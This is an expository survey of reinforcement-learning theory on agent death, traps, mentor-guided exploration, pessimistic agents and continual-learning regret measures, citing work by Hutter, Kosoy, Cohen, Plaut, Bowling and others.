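In the destruction theorem, every history is endless, so even a wrecked robot keeps receiving percepts. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proposed representing an agent's death more directly, using a detail of AIXI's definition. AIXI's candidate environments are programs, and some of these compute forever without producing the next percept. No algorithm can filter them all out, so the probabilities that AIXI gives to its possible next percepts may add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call such a distribution a semimeasure.

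After history h and action a, the missing probability in an environment ν is

L = 1 − (sum over all percepts e of ν(e), given h and a)

Martin and colleagues interpret L as the chance that the agent dies at this step. If the probabilities of the possible percepts sum to 0.97, L is 0.03, a 3% chance of death. This interpretation fits the formal set-up because the agent chooses each action based on a history that ends in a percept, so if no percept arrives, it can never act again.

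They compare this with a "death state", a trap in which the agent receives the same percept forever, whatever it does. They prove that the two representations give every policy the same value if the reward in the death state is 0. An agent can therefore take death into account without an explicit concept of it. For instance, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 that earns 1 at every step while alive has a value of 1 if it cannot die, and about 0.5 if it has a 1% chance of dying at each step.

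Because death has a hidden reward of 0, subtracting the same number from every reward can make an agent choose to die. Suppose an agent that knows its environment stands at the edge of a cliff, where staying put earns 0.5 per step and jumping means certain death. Staying has a value of 0.5 and jumping has a value of 0, so the agent stays. If every reward is lowered by 1, so that rewards run from −1 to 0, staying is worth −0.5. Jumping is still worth 0, because a dead agent receives no rewards to lower, so the agent jumps. With ordinary probabilities, adding the same number to every reward never changes what an agent prefers.

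Martin and colleagues conclude that the reward range determines how strongly such an agent tries to preserve itself. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard, because the agent would then destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself toward superintelligence. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be a serious design problem.

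### Survivors underestimate the risk

An agent that doesn't know its environment has to estimate its risk of death without ever observing its own death. Suppose it starts by giving equal probability to two environments, one with a 1% risk of death at every step and another that is identical but safe. Surviving a step is certain in the safe environment and has a probability of 0.99 in the risky one, so each step the agent survives makes it more confident that its environment is safe. After 500 steps, it gives the safe environment a probability of 99.3% and estimates its risk of dying at the next step at about 1 in 15,000, even if the real risk is still 1 in 100.

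Martin and colleagues prove that this happens to AIXI in general. Its belief in the safe counterpart of a risky true environment never falls relative to its belief in the true one, and rises whenever the agent survives a real risk. As long as AIXI survives, its estimate of the chance of death on its actual path goes to zero, whatever the true chance is. This inference uses Bayes' rule correctly, but only agents lucky enough to survive can make it.

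This makes repeated exploration more dangerous. If 1,000 robots each take a 1% risk 500 times, about seven will survive on average, and each survivor will have good Bayesian grounds for believing that the stairwell is harmless. An agent that never takes the risk learns nothing about it. AIXI never jumps off the cliff, so it may believe indefinitely that jumping is fatal. According to Martin and colleagues, AIXI learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it cannot die.

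### Missing probability as ignorance

The link between missing probability and death is an interpretation. A program that stops producing output makes no further predictions, which is not obviously the same as predicting that the agent will die. Conversely, a program that simulates a warehouse in detail might keep running after the robot is crushed and predict black camera images forever. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write that they know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death.

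One proposal is to treat the missing probability as total ignorance. If 3% of the probability is missing, the agent has no idea how to divide that 3% among the possible continuations. Its beliefs then correspond to a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, with one distribution for each way of filling the gap. To compare policies, the agent can calculate each policy's expected reward under every distribution in the set and take the lowest figure. The Choquet integral gives this worst-case value directly.

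If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value as death. For an AIXI with rewards between 0 and 1, the two readings therefore lead to the same behaviour. They differ when the lowest reward is not 0, as the cliff shows:

| Value of each choice at the cliff | Rewards from 0 to 1 | Rewards from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.5 | −0.5 |
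| Jump, if missing probability is death | 0 | 0 |
| Jump, if missing probability is ignorance | 0 | −1 |

When rewards run from −1 to 0, the worst continuation is −1 at every step. Its value drops by the same amount as that of every other continuation, so the agent stays put in both columns.

The readings can also differ in the opposite direction. In what Wyeth and Hutter call the perilous environment, action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent chooses it there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so always choosing action 1 is worth 1. If missing probability is read as death, always choosing action 2 is worth only 2/3. If it is read as ignorance, the agent assumes the worst possible rewards after the predictions stop, which are 1 at every step because this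 environment has no lower reward. Always choosing action 2 is then worth 4/3, so this "pessimistic" agent prefers it, which is reckless if the interaction does end in death.

Wyeth and Hutter found that the ignorance reading has a mathematical advantage. For a broad class of goals, a program can approximate the worst-case value from below, getting ever closer without exceeding it. Under the death reading, this is generally impossible when some rewards are negative. But they concede that ignorance does not in itself justify assuming the worst. An agent could instead ignore the programs that have stopped producing output and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. It would then treat every environment as safe, which is little improvement for an agent that can die.

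The death reading can also express goals that the worst-case rule cannot. It lets a designer assign any value to a history that ends, so an agent could prefer to finish a job and then stop existing. Under the worst-case rule, a history that ends is worth only as much as its worst possible continuation, so no continuation can be worse than ending. Wyeth and Hutter describe their analysis as exploratory and leave open which reading a universal agent should use.

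## Can a mentor or caution keep an agent out of traps?

An agent that learns only by trial and error may discover a trap only by entering it. Kosoy concludes that such an agent needs prior knowledge of its environment. People already have this knowledge for any task they can do, and the difficulty is getting it into the agent. Designers could try to specify it formally, but much of what people know about danger is intuitive and hard to formalise. They could instead provide a mentor, a trusted person or policy that chooses actions when the agent defers.

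### Why Bayesian planning is not enough

A Bayesian agent without a mentor can still choose the plan with the highest expected reward under its prior. Kosoy calls a prior learnable if some algorithm's average regret under that prior becomes a negligible share of the available reward as the agent grows more farsighted. In general, a prior that contains traps is not learnable. For example, if the two heaven-and-hell environments each have probability 1/2, every agent loses half the reward on average.

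Bayes optimality is then the obvious fallback standard, but Kosoy notes that finding an exactly Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard in the number of states and candidate environments. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no efficient exact solution, so the computing time would become impractical even with fairly few states and environments. Where there are no traps, an agent can save computation by acting on a guess, as Thompson sampling does, and make up for its mistakes later. This shortcut fails when there are traps, and Kosoy regards finding workable approximations as the central question.

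### Letting a mentor explore

Mentee, which Cohen and colleagues proposed alongside their destruction theorem, starts with a prior over all computable environments and another over the policies that its mentor might be following. Both priors include the truth and contain a finite amount of uncertainty. At each step, Mentee does the following:

1. For every number of steps m, calculate how much it would expect to learn about the environment and the mentor if the mentor took over for m steps.
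2. Combine these amounts into a probability β.
3. Defer to the mentor with probability β. Otherwise, take the action with the best expected results under current beliefs.
4. Update the beliefs about the environment and, if the mentor acted, about the mentor's policy.

The probability of deferring is

β = sum over m = 1, 2, 3, … and k = 0, …, m − 1 of 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min{ 1, (η/m) × G(m, k) }

where G(m, k) is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps of mentoring, and η is a constant. If η and every G were 1, β would be 64%. If every G fell to 0.01, β would be 0.64%.

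Cohen and colleagues prove that β shrinks to zero with probability 1 and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor:

liminf [ V(Mentee, μ, h) − V(mentor, μ, h) ] ≥ 0 with probability 1, as t → ∞

Here liminf is the lowest value that the difference keeps coming arbitrarily close to in the long run. The mentor need not be an expert, and Mentee may end up doing better than the mentor.

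The proof closely follows the one for Inq, with mentoring in place of expeditions. Once the mentor has almost nothing left to teach, Mentee's predictions about the mentor's behaviour and its own are nearly correct. If the mentor's policy were worth more than its own, Mentee would notice and switch to it. Like Inq's guarantee, the theorems require an effective horizon that stays bounded for each tolerance, as it does with geometric discounting.

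The researchers tested Mentee in the 10 by 10 mazes with traps that caught Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than the other three agents and more than its mentor. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps, plus or minus 2.5 percentage points, and other random seeds gave similar results.

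Mentee's prior, which all the agents shared, probably helped too. It gave each tile an equal chance of being empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. An unknown tile therefore had an estimated 25% risk of being a trap, close to the true 20%, which is enough for an agent that maximises expected reward to avoid stepping on it.

Cohen and colleagues claim only that Mentee's exploration is safe, and acknowledge that it could still destroy itself while pursuing reward. In the earlier lever example, if Mentee assigns the good outcome a probability of 0.6, it expects more reward from pulling the lever than the steady 0.5, so it will pull as soon as it acts for itself. It will do so even if the mentor always leaves the lever alone, because its prior treats the mentor's policy and the environment as independent, which makes the mentor's restraint no evidence to Mentee that the lever is dangerous. If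 the lever turns out to be bad, the guarantee still holds, because the mentor could not earn any reward from that point either.

### Delegating when an action might be a trap

In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent does treat the mentor's choices as evidence of danger. Kosoy gives it a finite list of hypotheses, each of which pairs a candidate environment with a policy the mentor would follow there. Every environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states, which the agent can see. Under every hypothesis, the mentor never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state takes a long-term optimal action with a probability greater than ε. The agent then repeats these steps:

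1. Draw a hypothesis according to current beliefs and keep it for a fixed interval.
2. Before taking the action that is best under this hypothesis, check whether the mentor might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe. If not, delegate.
3. Update beliefs, using the mentor's choice as evidence after a delegation, and discard any hypothesis whose probability has become very small.

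Delegating to a mentor solves the heaven and hell problem in one step. Suppose the agent is either in environment L, where the mentor goes left, or in environment R, where the mentor goes right. The agent samples the hypothesis that it is in L and wants to go left, but it delegates because the mentor would never go left in R. The mentor then goes left, which rules out R and takes the agent to heaven.

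Kosoy's agent can surpass its mentor because the mentor sometimes chooses well, and once the agent knows which action is best, it can take that action every time. In an environment without traps, even a mentor who acts at random meets Kosoy's conditions, and an agent that always delegated to that mentor would perform as poorly as the mentor does.

With a discount factor of γ, Kosoy proves that

regret ≤ C × (N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + A) × (τ + 1))^(1/4) × (1 − γ)^(1/4)

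for γ close enough to 1. Regret here is the share of the maximum reward that the agent loses compared with the best policy from the first step, so falling into a trap counts in full. N is the number of hypotheses, A the number of actions, τ a measure of how costly a recoverable mistake can be, and C an unspecified constant. The number of delegations grows like (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the agent's planning horizon, roughly 1/(1 − γ), becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on regret falls tenfold and the number of delegations grows about tenfold.

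The bound is useful only for extremely long lives. With ten hypotheses, ten actions, ε = 0.1, τ = 9 and C = 1, guaranteeing a regret of at most 1% requires a horizon of about 5 × 10¹⁶ steps, or 1.5 billion years at one step per second. The agent may do much better in practice. It must also know the discount factor in advance, because the length of its intervals and the threshold for discarding hypotheses depend on that factor.

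### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

An agent in a large world may never see exactly the same state twice. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that it can transfer what it learns between similar situations, which they call local generalization. Let μ(x, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in situation x, and let m(x) be the mentor's action there. For any two situations x and x′,

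| μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

where L is a constant. An action that the mentor approved for a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, for instance, should be almost as safe for a similar spot of 3.1 mm.

This assumption is not enough by itself. Suppose situations are random numbers between 0 and 1, and an agent makes a million choices between two actions. The range is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one action is safe, and the other has a risk of catastrophe that rises from zero at the section's edges to 1 in 20,000 in its middle. Which action is safe varies independently from section to section. An agent that asks the mentor 1,000 times has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is at best about 1 in 77,000, although the mentor always avoids it. The impossibility theorem of Plaut and colleagues generalises this construction.

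The mentor's policy must therefore also come from a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every way of assigning one of two actions to each situation. The class of rules "brake if the obstacle is nearer than d metres" has a VC dimension of 1. The agent can learn if the dimension is finite and situations are not too concentrated in a few places.

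The agent predicts what the mentor would do by weighting the candidate policies. It then finds the most similar situation in which the mentor took the predicted action. If that situation is more than a distance ε away, the agent asks for help. Otherwise it acts on its prediction. It also occasionally asks at random to improve the weights. The random questions keep wrong predictions rare, and the distance check ensures that each wrong prediction raises the risk of catastrophe by at most L × ε. With suitable settings, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor's and the rate at which it asks both go to zero as the planned number of steps grows.

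An agent can avoid catastrophe without earning much reward. The 2024 paper left open whether an agent with a single attempt could also achieve sublinear regret while asking questions ever more rarely, when some actions are irreversible. In a follow-up, Plaut and colleagues prove that the same algorithm does this. They divide the agent's regret into the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor would and the loss from acting worse than the mentor in the states it reaches. An agent whose total extra risk goes to zero rarely loses much in either way. The agent is compared with the mentor from the first step, so an agent that ends up in hell when its mentor would have reached heaven has linear regret.

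If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the agent's regret and the number of questions it asks its mentor both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) over T steps. The next table shows this growth as a share of all steps, T^(−1/(2n+2)), without constant and logarithmic factors.

| Numbers that describe a situation | A million steps | A trillion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
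| 10 | 53% | 28% |
| 100 | 93% | 87% |

With a hundred numbers describing the situation, which is few for a camera image, the agent could ask for help at almost every step of a very long life and still stay within the bound. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The agent must see the full state and measure similarity perfectly, and recognising unfamiliar situations is still a major open problem. They suggest the agent would ask far fewer questions if it started with a set of recorded examples.

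### How the guarantees compare

| | Mentee | Delegative reinforcement learning | Asking for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible environments | All computable ones | A finite list of processes with finitely many visible states | Processes with infinitely many visible states |
| What the agent starts with | Priors that include the true environment and the mentor's policy | A list that includes the true environment and the mentor's policy in it | A learnable class that includes the mentor's policy, and a way to measure similarity |
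| What the mentor must do | Anything, for the theorems to hold | Avoid every trap and sometimes take the best action | Act in a way that carries over to similar situations |
| When the agent asks | When it expects to learn a lot | When the mentor might never take the action | When the situation is unfamiliar, and occasionally at random |
| Standard of comparison | The mentor, from the agent's current situation | The best policy, from the first step | The mentor, from the first step |
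| Horizon | Bounded | Discount factor close to 1 | A long, fixed number of steps |

Mentee covers by far the most environments, but its guarantee is the weakest because the guarantee does not account for traps the agent has already entered. Kosoy's guarantee is the strongest, but it requires the most from the mentor and holds in the smallest class of environments.

### Acting on the worst plausible case

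An agent can also avoid danger by being pessimistic. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Michael Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that keeps candidate environments, starting with the most probable, until their probabilities add up to a chosen level, such as 99%. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across them. In the lever example, an agent that gives the good outcome a probability of 0.6 would keep both candidates at the 99% level. Pulling the lever is worth 0 in the worst case and leaving it alone is worth 0.5, so the agent leaves it alone. At a level of 50%, it would keep only the good candidate and pull the lever.

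This rule can protect against dangers that no designer thought of. For any simple kind of event that has never happened, some candidate environment fits all the evidence so far but gives a reward of 0 forever once the event occurs. An agent pessimistic enough to keep that candidate has a reason to avoid the event. Under an assumption about the class of candidates, Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will very probably never cause an unprecedented event. A dogmatic prior deters AIXI from trying anything new in much the same way, by making it expect punishment. The pessimistic agent has a better source of precedents because it leaves exploration to a mentor. It eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while deferring to the mentor less and less.

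A designer can make an ordinary Bayesian agent cautious in a similar way, by having it believe that rewards could fall far below 0 even though the real ones lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent earns 0.9 per step and considers a new scheme that would probably earn 1. If it assigns a 0.1% chance to the scheme leading to −1,000 at every step, the scheme's expected reward is about −0.001 per step, so the agent keeps doing what it already does. This caution also makes the agent turn down new schemes that would have worked.

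### Keeping a way back

Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel proposed in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) that an agent should explore only states it can probably return from. For example, their simulated Mars rover would enter a crater only if it could probably climb out. Finding all the policies that meet this condition is NP-hard, so their algorithm uses a stricter condition that is easier to check. The agent has to estimate its chance of returning before it sets out, so the rover needs roughly correct beliefs about slopes and its wheels. The rule also forbids irreversible actions that are worth taking, such as pulling the lever when it is good.

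Kosoy has sketched a way for an agent to expand the set of actions it knows to be safe. Each hypothesis comes with a list of safe actions, and the agent at first takes only actions that are safe under all of them. What it learns may rule out some hypotheses and so add actions to the set. For example, a warehouse robot confined to the main aisle might see from there that the upper floor has a railing, and could then go upstairs. Checking whether this procedure will find a good policy takes a manageable amount of computation, unlike checking whether an arbitrary prior is learnable, which is NP-hard. In heaven and hell, the procedure cannot start, because neither action is safe under both hypotheses. Kosoy concludes that an agent should be optimistic about uncertainty it can resolve with little loss and pessimistic about uncertainty it can resolve only by risking a large loss.

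### Doing nothing, or caring only about the present episode

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor but can always abstain for a reward of 0. If it acts, it follows an existing policy that works well in familiar situations but could lose any amount in unfamiliar ones. The reward from acting cannot exceed 1 and changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations.

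An agent that always acts in the first round, whatever the situation, provably can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. But caution can't always help. Suppose every situation in a life of T rounds lies at distance T from the familiar one. A single action could then lose about L × T, where L limits how fast rewards change with distance, while never acting could mean missing a reward of 1 in every round. No agent can guarantee sublinear regret in this case. A cautious agent can achieve sublinear expected regret if the situations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. It acts only within a trusted region, which is wider for longer lives, and stops acting wherever the evidence shows that acting is harmful. However, assuming independent draws excludes traps in the usual sense, because nothing the agent does affects which situation comes next.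 The agent also needs a safe way to do nothing, which a program that recommends treatments may have but an autopilot in mid-flight does not.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, by Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Hutter, describes an agent that maximises only the reward of the current episode. Nobody resets the world when the episode ends, so the agent's effects on it remain, but the agent has no incentive to prepare for later episodes. A human operator sits with the computer in a sealed room, and the episode ends if the operator leaves, so the agent has little to gain from influencing the world outside. This design removes a motive for causing lasting harm, but it does not prevent accidents.

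### The mentor must already avoid the traps

When an agent asks for help, the mentor has to avoid the traps instead. Kosoy's theorem does not cover a mentor who makes even rare fatal mistakes. If the mentor entered a trap in one of every 10,000 delegations, an agent that delegated 1,000 times would have about a 10% chance of ending up in one. Plaut and colleagues allow a fallible mentor, but by their definition an agent that follows its mentor into a trap has no regret. They say that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid that application altogether.

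A safe mentor may also not know why its behaviour is safe. Cohen and colleagues prefer a mentor who vetoes dangerous actions, if the mentor can recognise them, because vetoes interfere least with the agent. In complex environments, however, people may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and they might not recognise the danger if an agent proposed it. An agent that simply imitated the mentor would then be safer than one that relied on the mentor's veto.

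A mentor who acts safely alone may not do so when sharing control with an agent, because the mentor may take over halfway through a plan they do not understand, such as the construction of a nuclear reactor. Kosoy suggests that the mentor keep a diary of the reasons for each action. An agent that took only the actions its mentor might take would then have to write explanations too, because the mentor would not build a reactor without explaining why. This helps if the explanations are honest and the mentor can follow them.

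### Where did people get this knowledge?

Children explore a lot and survive because adults keep them away from the worst dangers. Cohen and colleagues describe parents as making a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so the child may break an arm but not a neck. The parents learned from their own parents, and evolution supplied some fears and reflexes. But Kosoy notes that this chain of teachers has to begin somewhere, and humanity as a whole had no mentor.

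Kosoy tentatively suggests that people happen to live in a favourable environment, where one person or a small group can rarely lead all of humanity into a trap, and large numbers of people rarely try the same unusual behaviour at once. Human history is then roughly like episodic learning, with each life as an episode. Someone who eats a poisonous mushroom dies, and others learn from the death. Early experimenters with electricity and chemicals knew too little physics to rule out a disaster, yet their work did not destroy the world. Kosoy adds that this explanation is not encouraging about humanity's chances of surviving the risks from AI.

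A critic of this account could point to dangers that no one can learn about from the experience of a single lifetime. People have so far avoided nuclear war by reasoning about its consequences rather than by trial and error. They also restricted the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, using scientific knowledge that no individual could have gathered in a lifetime. Kosoy replies that later generations inherit what earlier ones learned, and that governments acted on the ozone layer only after some damage was visible.

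Kosoy also proposes a more demanding idea of a favourable environment, in which each stage of exploration teaches the agent enough to recognise the traps in the next. For example, someone who knows about ordinary bombs and radiation can tell that nuclear war would be a disaster. This would explain how people can avoid a danger the first time they meet it, but Kosoy concedes that it may be little more than assuming that the prior is learnable.

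The historical record is also a biased sample. Most species that ever lived are extinct, and only the descendants of survivors can look back and judge how dangerous the world was. They may underestimate the danger, as the robots that survived the stairwell would.

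## Should agents be judged by something other than optimality?

Most of the standards discussed so far compare an agent with an optimal policy. Some researchers in continual reinforcement learning, the study of agents that keep learning for as long as they run, think this is the wrong comparison for an agent with a single unrepeatable life. They think such an agent cannot find an optimal policy, store one or measure how far it falls short of one. They would judge it by how well it adapts to the situations it meets.

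### A world too big to learn

The main premise is Javed and Sutton's (2024) big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, so everything an agent knows is an approximation. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) explains that a small agent cannot store all the information its world offers, so it has to choose what to take in, keep and discard.

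An unchanging world can seem to change to an agent with little memory. Suppose a robot drives along an endless road and must pass each junction on the left or the right. The correct side earns a reward of 1 and the wrong side 0. Each junction's correct side is fixed, but the correct side is left for about 1,000 junctions in a row, then right for about 1,000, and so on in stretches of irregular length. A robot with a complete map would have nothing to learn. A robot that can remember only which side it is currently using earns about half the possible reward if it never switches. If it switches after every mistake, it misses one junction per stretch and earns about 99.9% of the possible reward.

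More memory does not necessarily solve the problem. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) proves that a learner comes arbitrarily close to the Bayesian ideal if its memory grows faster than the complexity of its world. If memory grows no faster, even the best possible learner eventually does worse as both grow, under an assumption about the learner's prior. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) argues that a real agent is always at this kind of disadvantage. It models the agent as a process running inside the environment, so the environment must have more capacity than the agent, however large the agent is.

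The premise is hard to deny for the world as a whole, but some tasks involve only part of it. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), a paper in favour of continual learning, gives the example of a checkers program that has provably solved the game and so could not improve its results by learning more.

### Agents that never stop learning

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, by David Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines a problem as continual reinforcement learning if the best agents never stop learning. The definition starts from a set of base policies, and a learning rule picks one of them after every new experience. An agent has stopped learning if it acts like a single base policy from some point onward, which a continual learner never does.

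If the base policies for the road are "always left" and "always right", the best robot keeps switching between them, so the problem is continual. But if the designer adds a third base policy, "keep to the same side after a success and switch after a failure", the best robot can adopt that policy at the start and never change it. It behaves as before, yet it no longer counts as a continual learner. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the definition depends on the choice of base policies, and reply that designers rarely have a free choice. For example, the base policies might be all possible settings of a neural network, and the available computing power limits the network's size.

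They also ran an experiment in a grid world that had ten versions, with different walls and rewards. At each step, the version had a 0.1% chance of changing without notice. They compared two forms of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how good each action is. One kept adjusting its estimates at a constant rate, and the other gradually stopped. Over 250 runs, the first earned more reward on average, which they call unsurprising.

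This definition keeps optimality, since the "best agents" are still those with the highest performance among the agents available, but it drops the search for a fixed solution. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* criticizes the field in general for that search. Researchers tend to picture an agent that plays backgammon or Go until it has mastered the game and can stop learning. The paper proposes treating learning as adaptation instead, which raises the questions of how to evaluate an agent and whether tools such as regret would still apply.

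This criticism applies less to general reinforcement learning than to the textbook version, because a policy that responds to the whole history can include a lifetime of learning. An optimal policy for the road exists and picks the correct side at every junction, but the robot can't store it.

The need for endless learning is also separate from the danger of traps. The robot on the road has to adapt forever, but each mistake affects at most one junction. In the heaven and hell example, a single action decides everything, and the agent has nothing useful to learn afterwards. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (Rojas and Lee, 2025) develops a way for continual learners to take account of risk as well as average reward, and its case study uses an ordinary average-reward Markov decision process. An argument for continual learning is therefore not, by itself, an argument against assuming that the agent can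 recover.

### Four foundations and their replacements

*Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025) combines both arguments. It rejects four foundations of ordinary research and proposes a replacement for each.

| Usual foundation | Objection | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| The environment is a Markov decision process, usually one in which the agent can get from any state to any other | Nobody can return to an earlier state of the real world | A history process, in which the next observation may depend on everything so far |
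| Learning should produce a lasting product, such as an optimal policy | Such a product would put an end to learning | Behaviour that responds to experience |
| The expected sum of rewards measures success | Estimating it requires restarting the world | Hindsight rationality |
| Benchmarks come in episodes | Continual learners have no advantage in them | Benchmarks without resets or a clearly visible state |

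"Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning" argues that four foundations of conventional reinforcement learning support one another, so it is hard to replace just one. The four are Markov decision processes, a focus on fixed results such as optimal policies, expected total reward as the measure of performance, and episodic benchmarks. Someone who wants an optimal policy, for instance, needs an environment in which an agent can learn one, and episodic benchmarks provide it.

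The history process is essentially the environment of general reinforcement learning, and a longer version of the paper credits Hutter's early work on AIXI. The two schools therefore agree on the problem but disagree about how to measure success. Behdin and colleagues point out that giving up Markov decision processes also means giving up the standard proofs that learning algorithms converge, which depend on the Markov property. They add that researchers still have to find out which weaker guarantees hold without it.

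The objection to expected reward also applies to average reward over a long life. An agent that cannot move freely between parts of its world may have a high average only because it happened to end up in a part with high rewards. Behdin and colleagues add that irreversible failures and shutdowns divide the worlds of many real systems in this way.

Researchers commonly give agents extra lives even when the benchmark has no episodes. Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe how designers of Atari agents try many settings for 200 million frames each, pick the best, and report its results over 200 million frames. An agent tuned this way benefits from lifetimes of trial and error that a real agent with one life would not have.

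### Regret from where the agent stood

Bowling and Elelimy want a standard that assumes nothing about the environment, and they borrow one from the theory of gambling on slot machines. If the payouts can follow any pattern, no method can guarantee a profit, but some methods guarantee that the gambler will do nearly as well as someone who had played the best single machine throughout. The guarantee concerns the gambler's choices, judged in hindsight. *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play* (2020), which Bowling co-wrote, applied this idea to repeated games and introduced the term "hindsight rational" for players with no regret.

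Bowling and Elelimy extend it to a life that never repeats. At every step, the agent's learning rule picks a policy. A deviation, written φ, is a systematic change to those picks. The simplest kind replaces every pick with the same fixed policy. The deviation regret over T steps is

ρ(φ) = (1/T) × sum over t = 1, …, T of ( E[ Gₜ | φ, hₜ ] − E[ Gₜ | agent, hₜ ] )

where Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … is the discounted reward over the next H steps. Both averages start from hₜ, the history that the agent really had when it reached step t. The agent is hindsight rational with respect to a set of deviations if ρ(φ) shrinks to zero for every deviation in the set.

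For example, suppose a robot can work or recharge at each step. Working with a full battery earns 1 and empties the battery. Working with an empty battery earns nothing. Recharging fills the battery and also earns nothing. For its first four steps, the robot works regardless of its battery. We compare this behavior with a fixed policy of working when the battery is full and recharging when it is empty, using undiscounted reward over two steps at a time.

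| Step | Battery | Robot's reward over two steps | Alternative's reward from the same situation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Empty | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Empty | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Empty | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The deviation regret after four steps is 3/4. If the robot adopts the better policy at step 5, every later difference is zero, and the regret falls to 3/1,000 after 1,000 steps. A robot that never changed would have a regret close to 1.

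The third row shows how this differs from ordinary regret. If the alternative had been in control from the beginning, its battery would have been full at step 3. The formula instead evaluates the alternative starting with the robot's empty battery.

### Can an agent measure its own regret?

The formula refers to rewards that the agent would have earned by acting differently, and the agent can't go back to find out what they were. Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025), in the longer version of the paper, show that it can still estimate them if its behaviour is random enough. Suppose an agent chooses between actions A and B by tossing a coin, and wants to estimate what it would have earned by always choosing A. On average, one in eight three-step stretches will be AAA. The agent counts the reward from those stretches eight times and ignores the rest, which gives the right answer on average.

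Elelimy and colleagues prove that such an estimate approaches the true deviation regret in every environment, provided the agent takes each action with at least some fixed probability at every step. The proof requires neither resets nor ergodicity. It does not show that any agent can reduce its regret to zero, and the paper offers no algorithm that does.

The estimate can also take very long to become accurate. For an agent that looks ten steps ahead, receives rewards of at most 1 and gives every action a probability of at least 10%, the bound in the proof guarantees an error below 0.1 with 95% confidence only after more than 10²⁴ steps. Actual estimates may be much better, and the paper also mentions other versions of the method that could reduce the error.

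The required randomness is a greater problem in environments with traps. To estimate its regret accurately, the agent has to keep taking every action at a fixed rate, including fatal ones.

Elelimy and colleagues took a simulated swimming robot that researchers usually train in episodes and ran it without resets for 50 million steps. They trained it with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, using ten random seeds. Every agent learned for a while, but all of them had failed by about 20 million steps. The researchers had saved copies of each agent's neural network during training. Once an agent had failed, the best of its earlier copies would almost always have earned more reward from the same situations.

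A falling average reward would also have revealed the failure, but not whether the agent or its circumstances caused it. The deviation regret shows that the agent could have done better from where it was, with a policy its network could represent. This is the best evidence that the measure is useful.

### What happens in a trap

Suppose an agent in the heaven and hell environment takes the wrong first action and ends up in hell, where no policy earns any reward. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an unlimited horizon, the right action would have been worth 100, so the first term of the sum is 100 and every later term is zero. Deviation regret averages these terms, and after 100,000 steps it is 0.001. An agent can therefore be hindsight rational even after a mistake that leaves it unable to earn any reward.

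In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) had already criticised this kind of comparison. They studied a player whose opponent can react to the player's past choices. Standard regret compares the player's result with how other actions would have done if the opponent had kept reacting to the original ones, which could never happen. They proposed policy regret, which compares the player's result with what would have happened if the player had acted differently from the start. In their example, the opponent punishes the player forever for one particular first move. A player who makes that move has zero standard regret, but policy regret that grows in proportion to time.

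Arora and colleagues also warned that an algorithm could lower its standard regret by finding and repeating an action that makes the opponent punish every possible next move. They wrote that such an algorithm is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". But no algorithm can keep policy regret sublinear against every opponent. Doing so requires a condition much like recoverability, such as an opponent whose responses depend only on a fixed number of recent rounds.

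The earlier lever example, in which a pull replaces a steady 0.5 per step with either 1 or 0 forever, shows that deviation regret can even favour entering a trap. With the same discount factor, and with pulling and not pulling both among the alternatives, the largest deviation regret over T steps is:

| | Lever is good | Lever is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Pull at step 1 | 0 | 50/T |
| Never pull | 50 | 0 |

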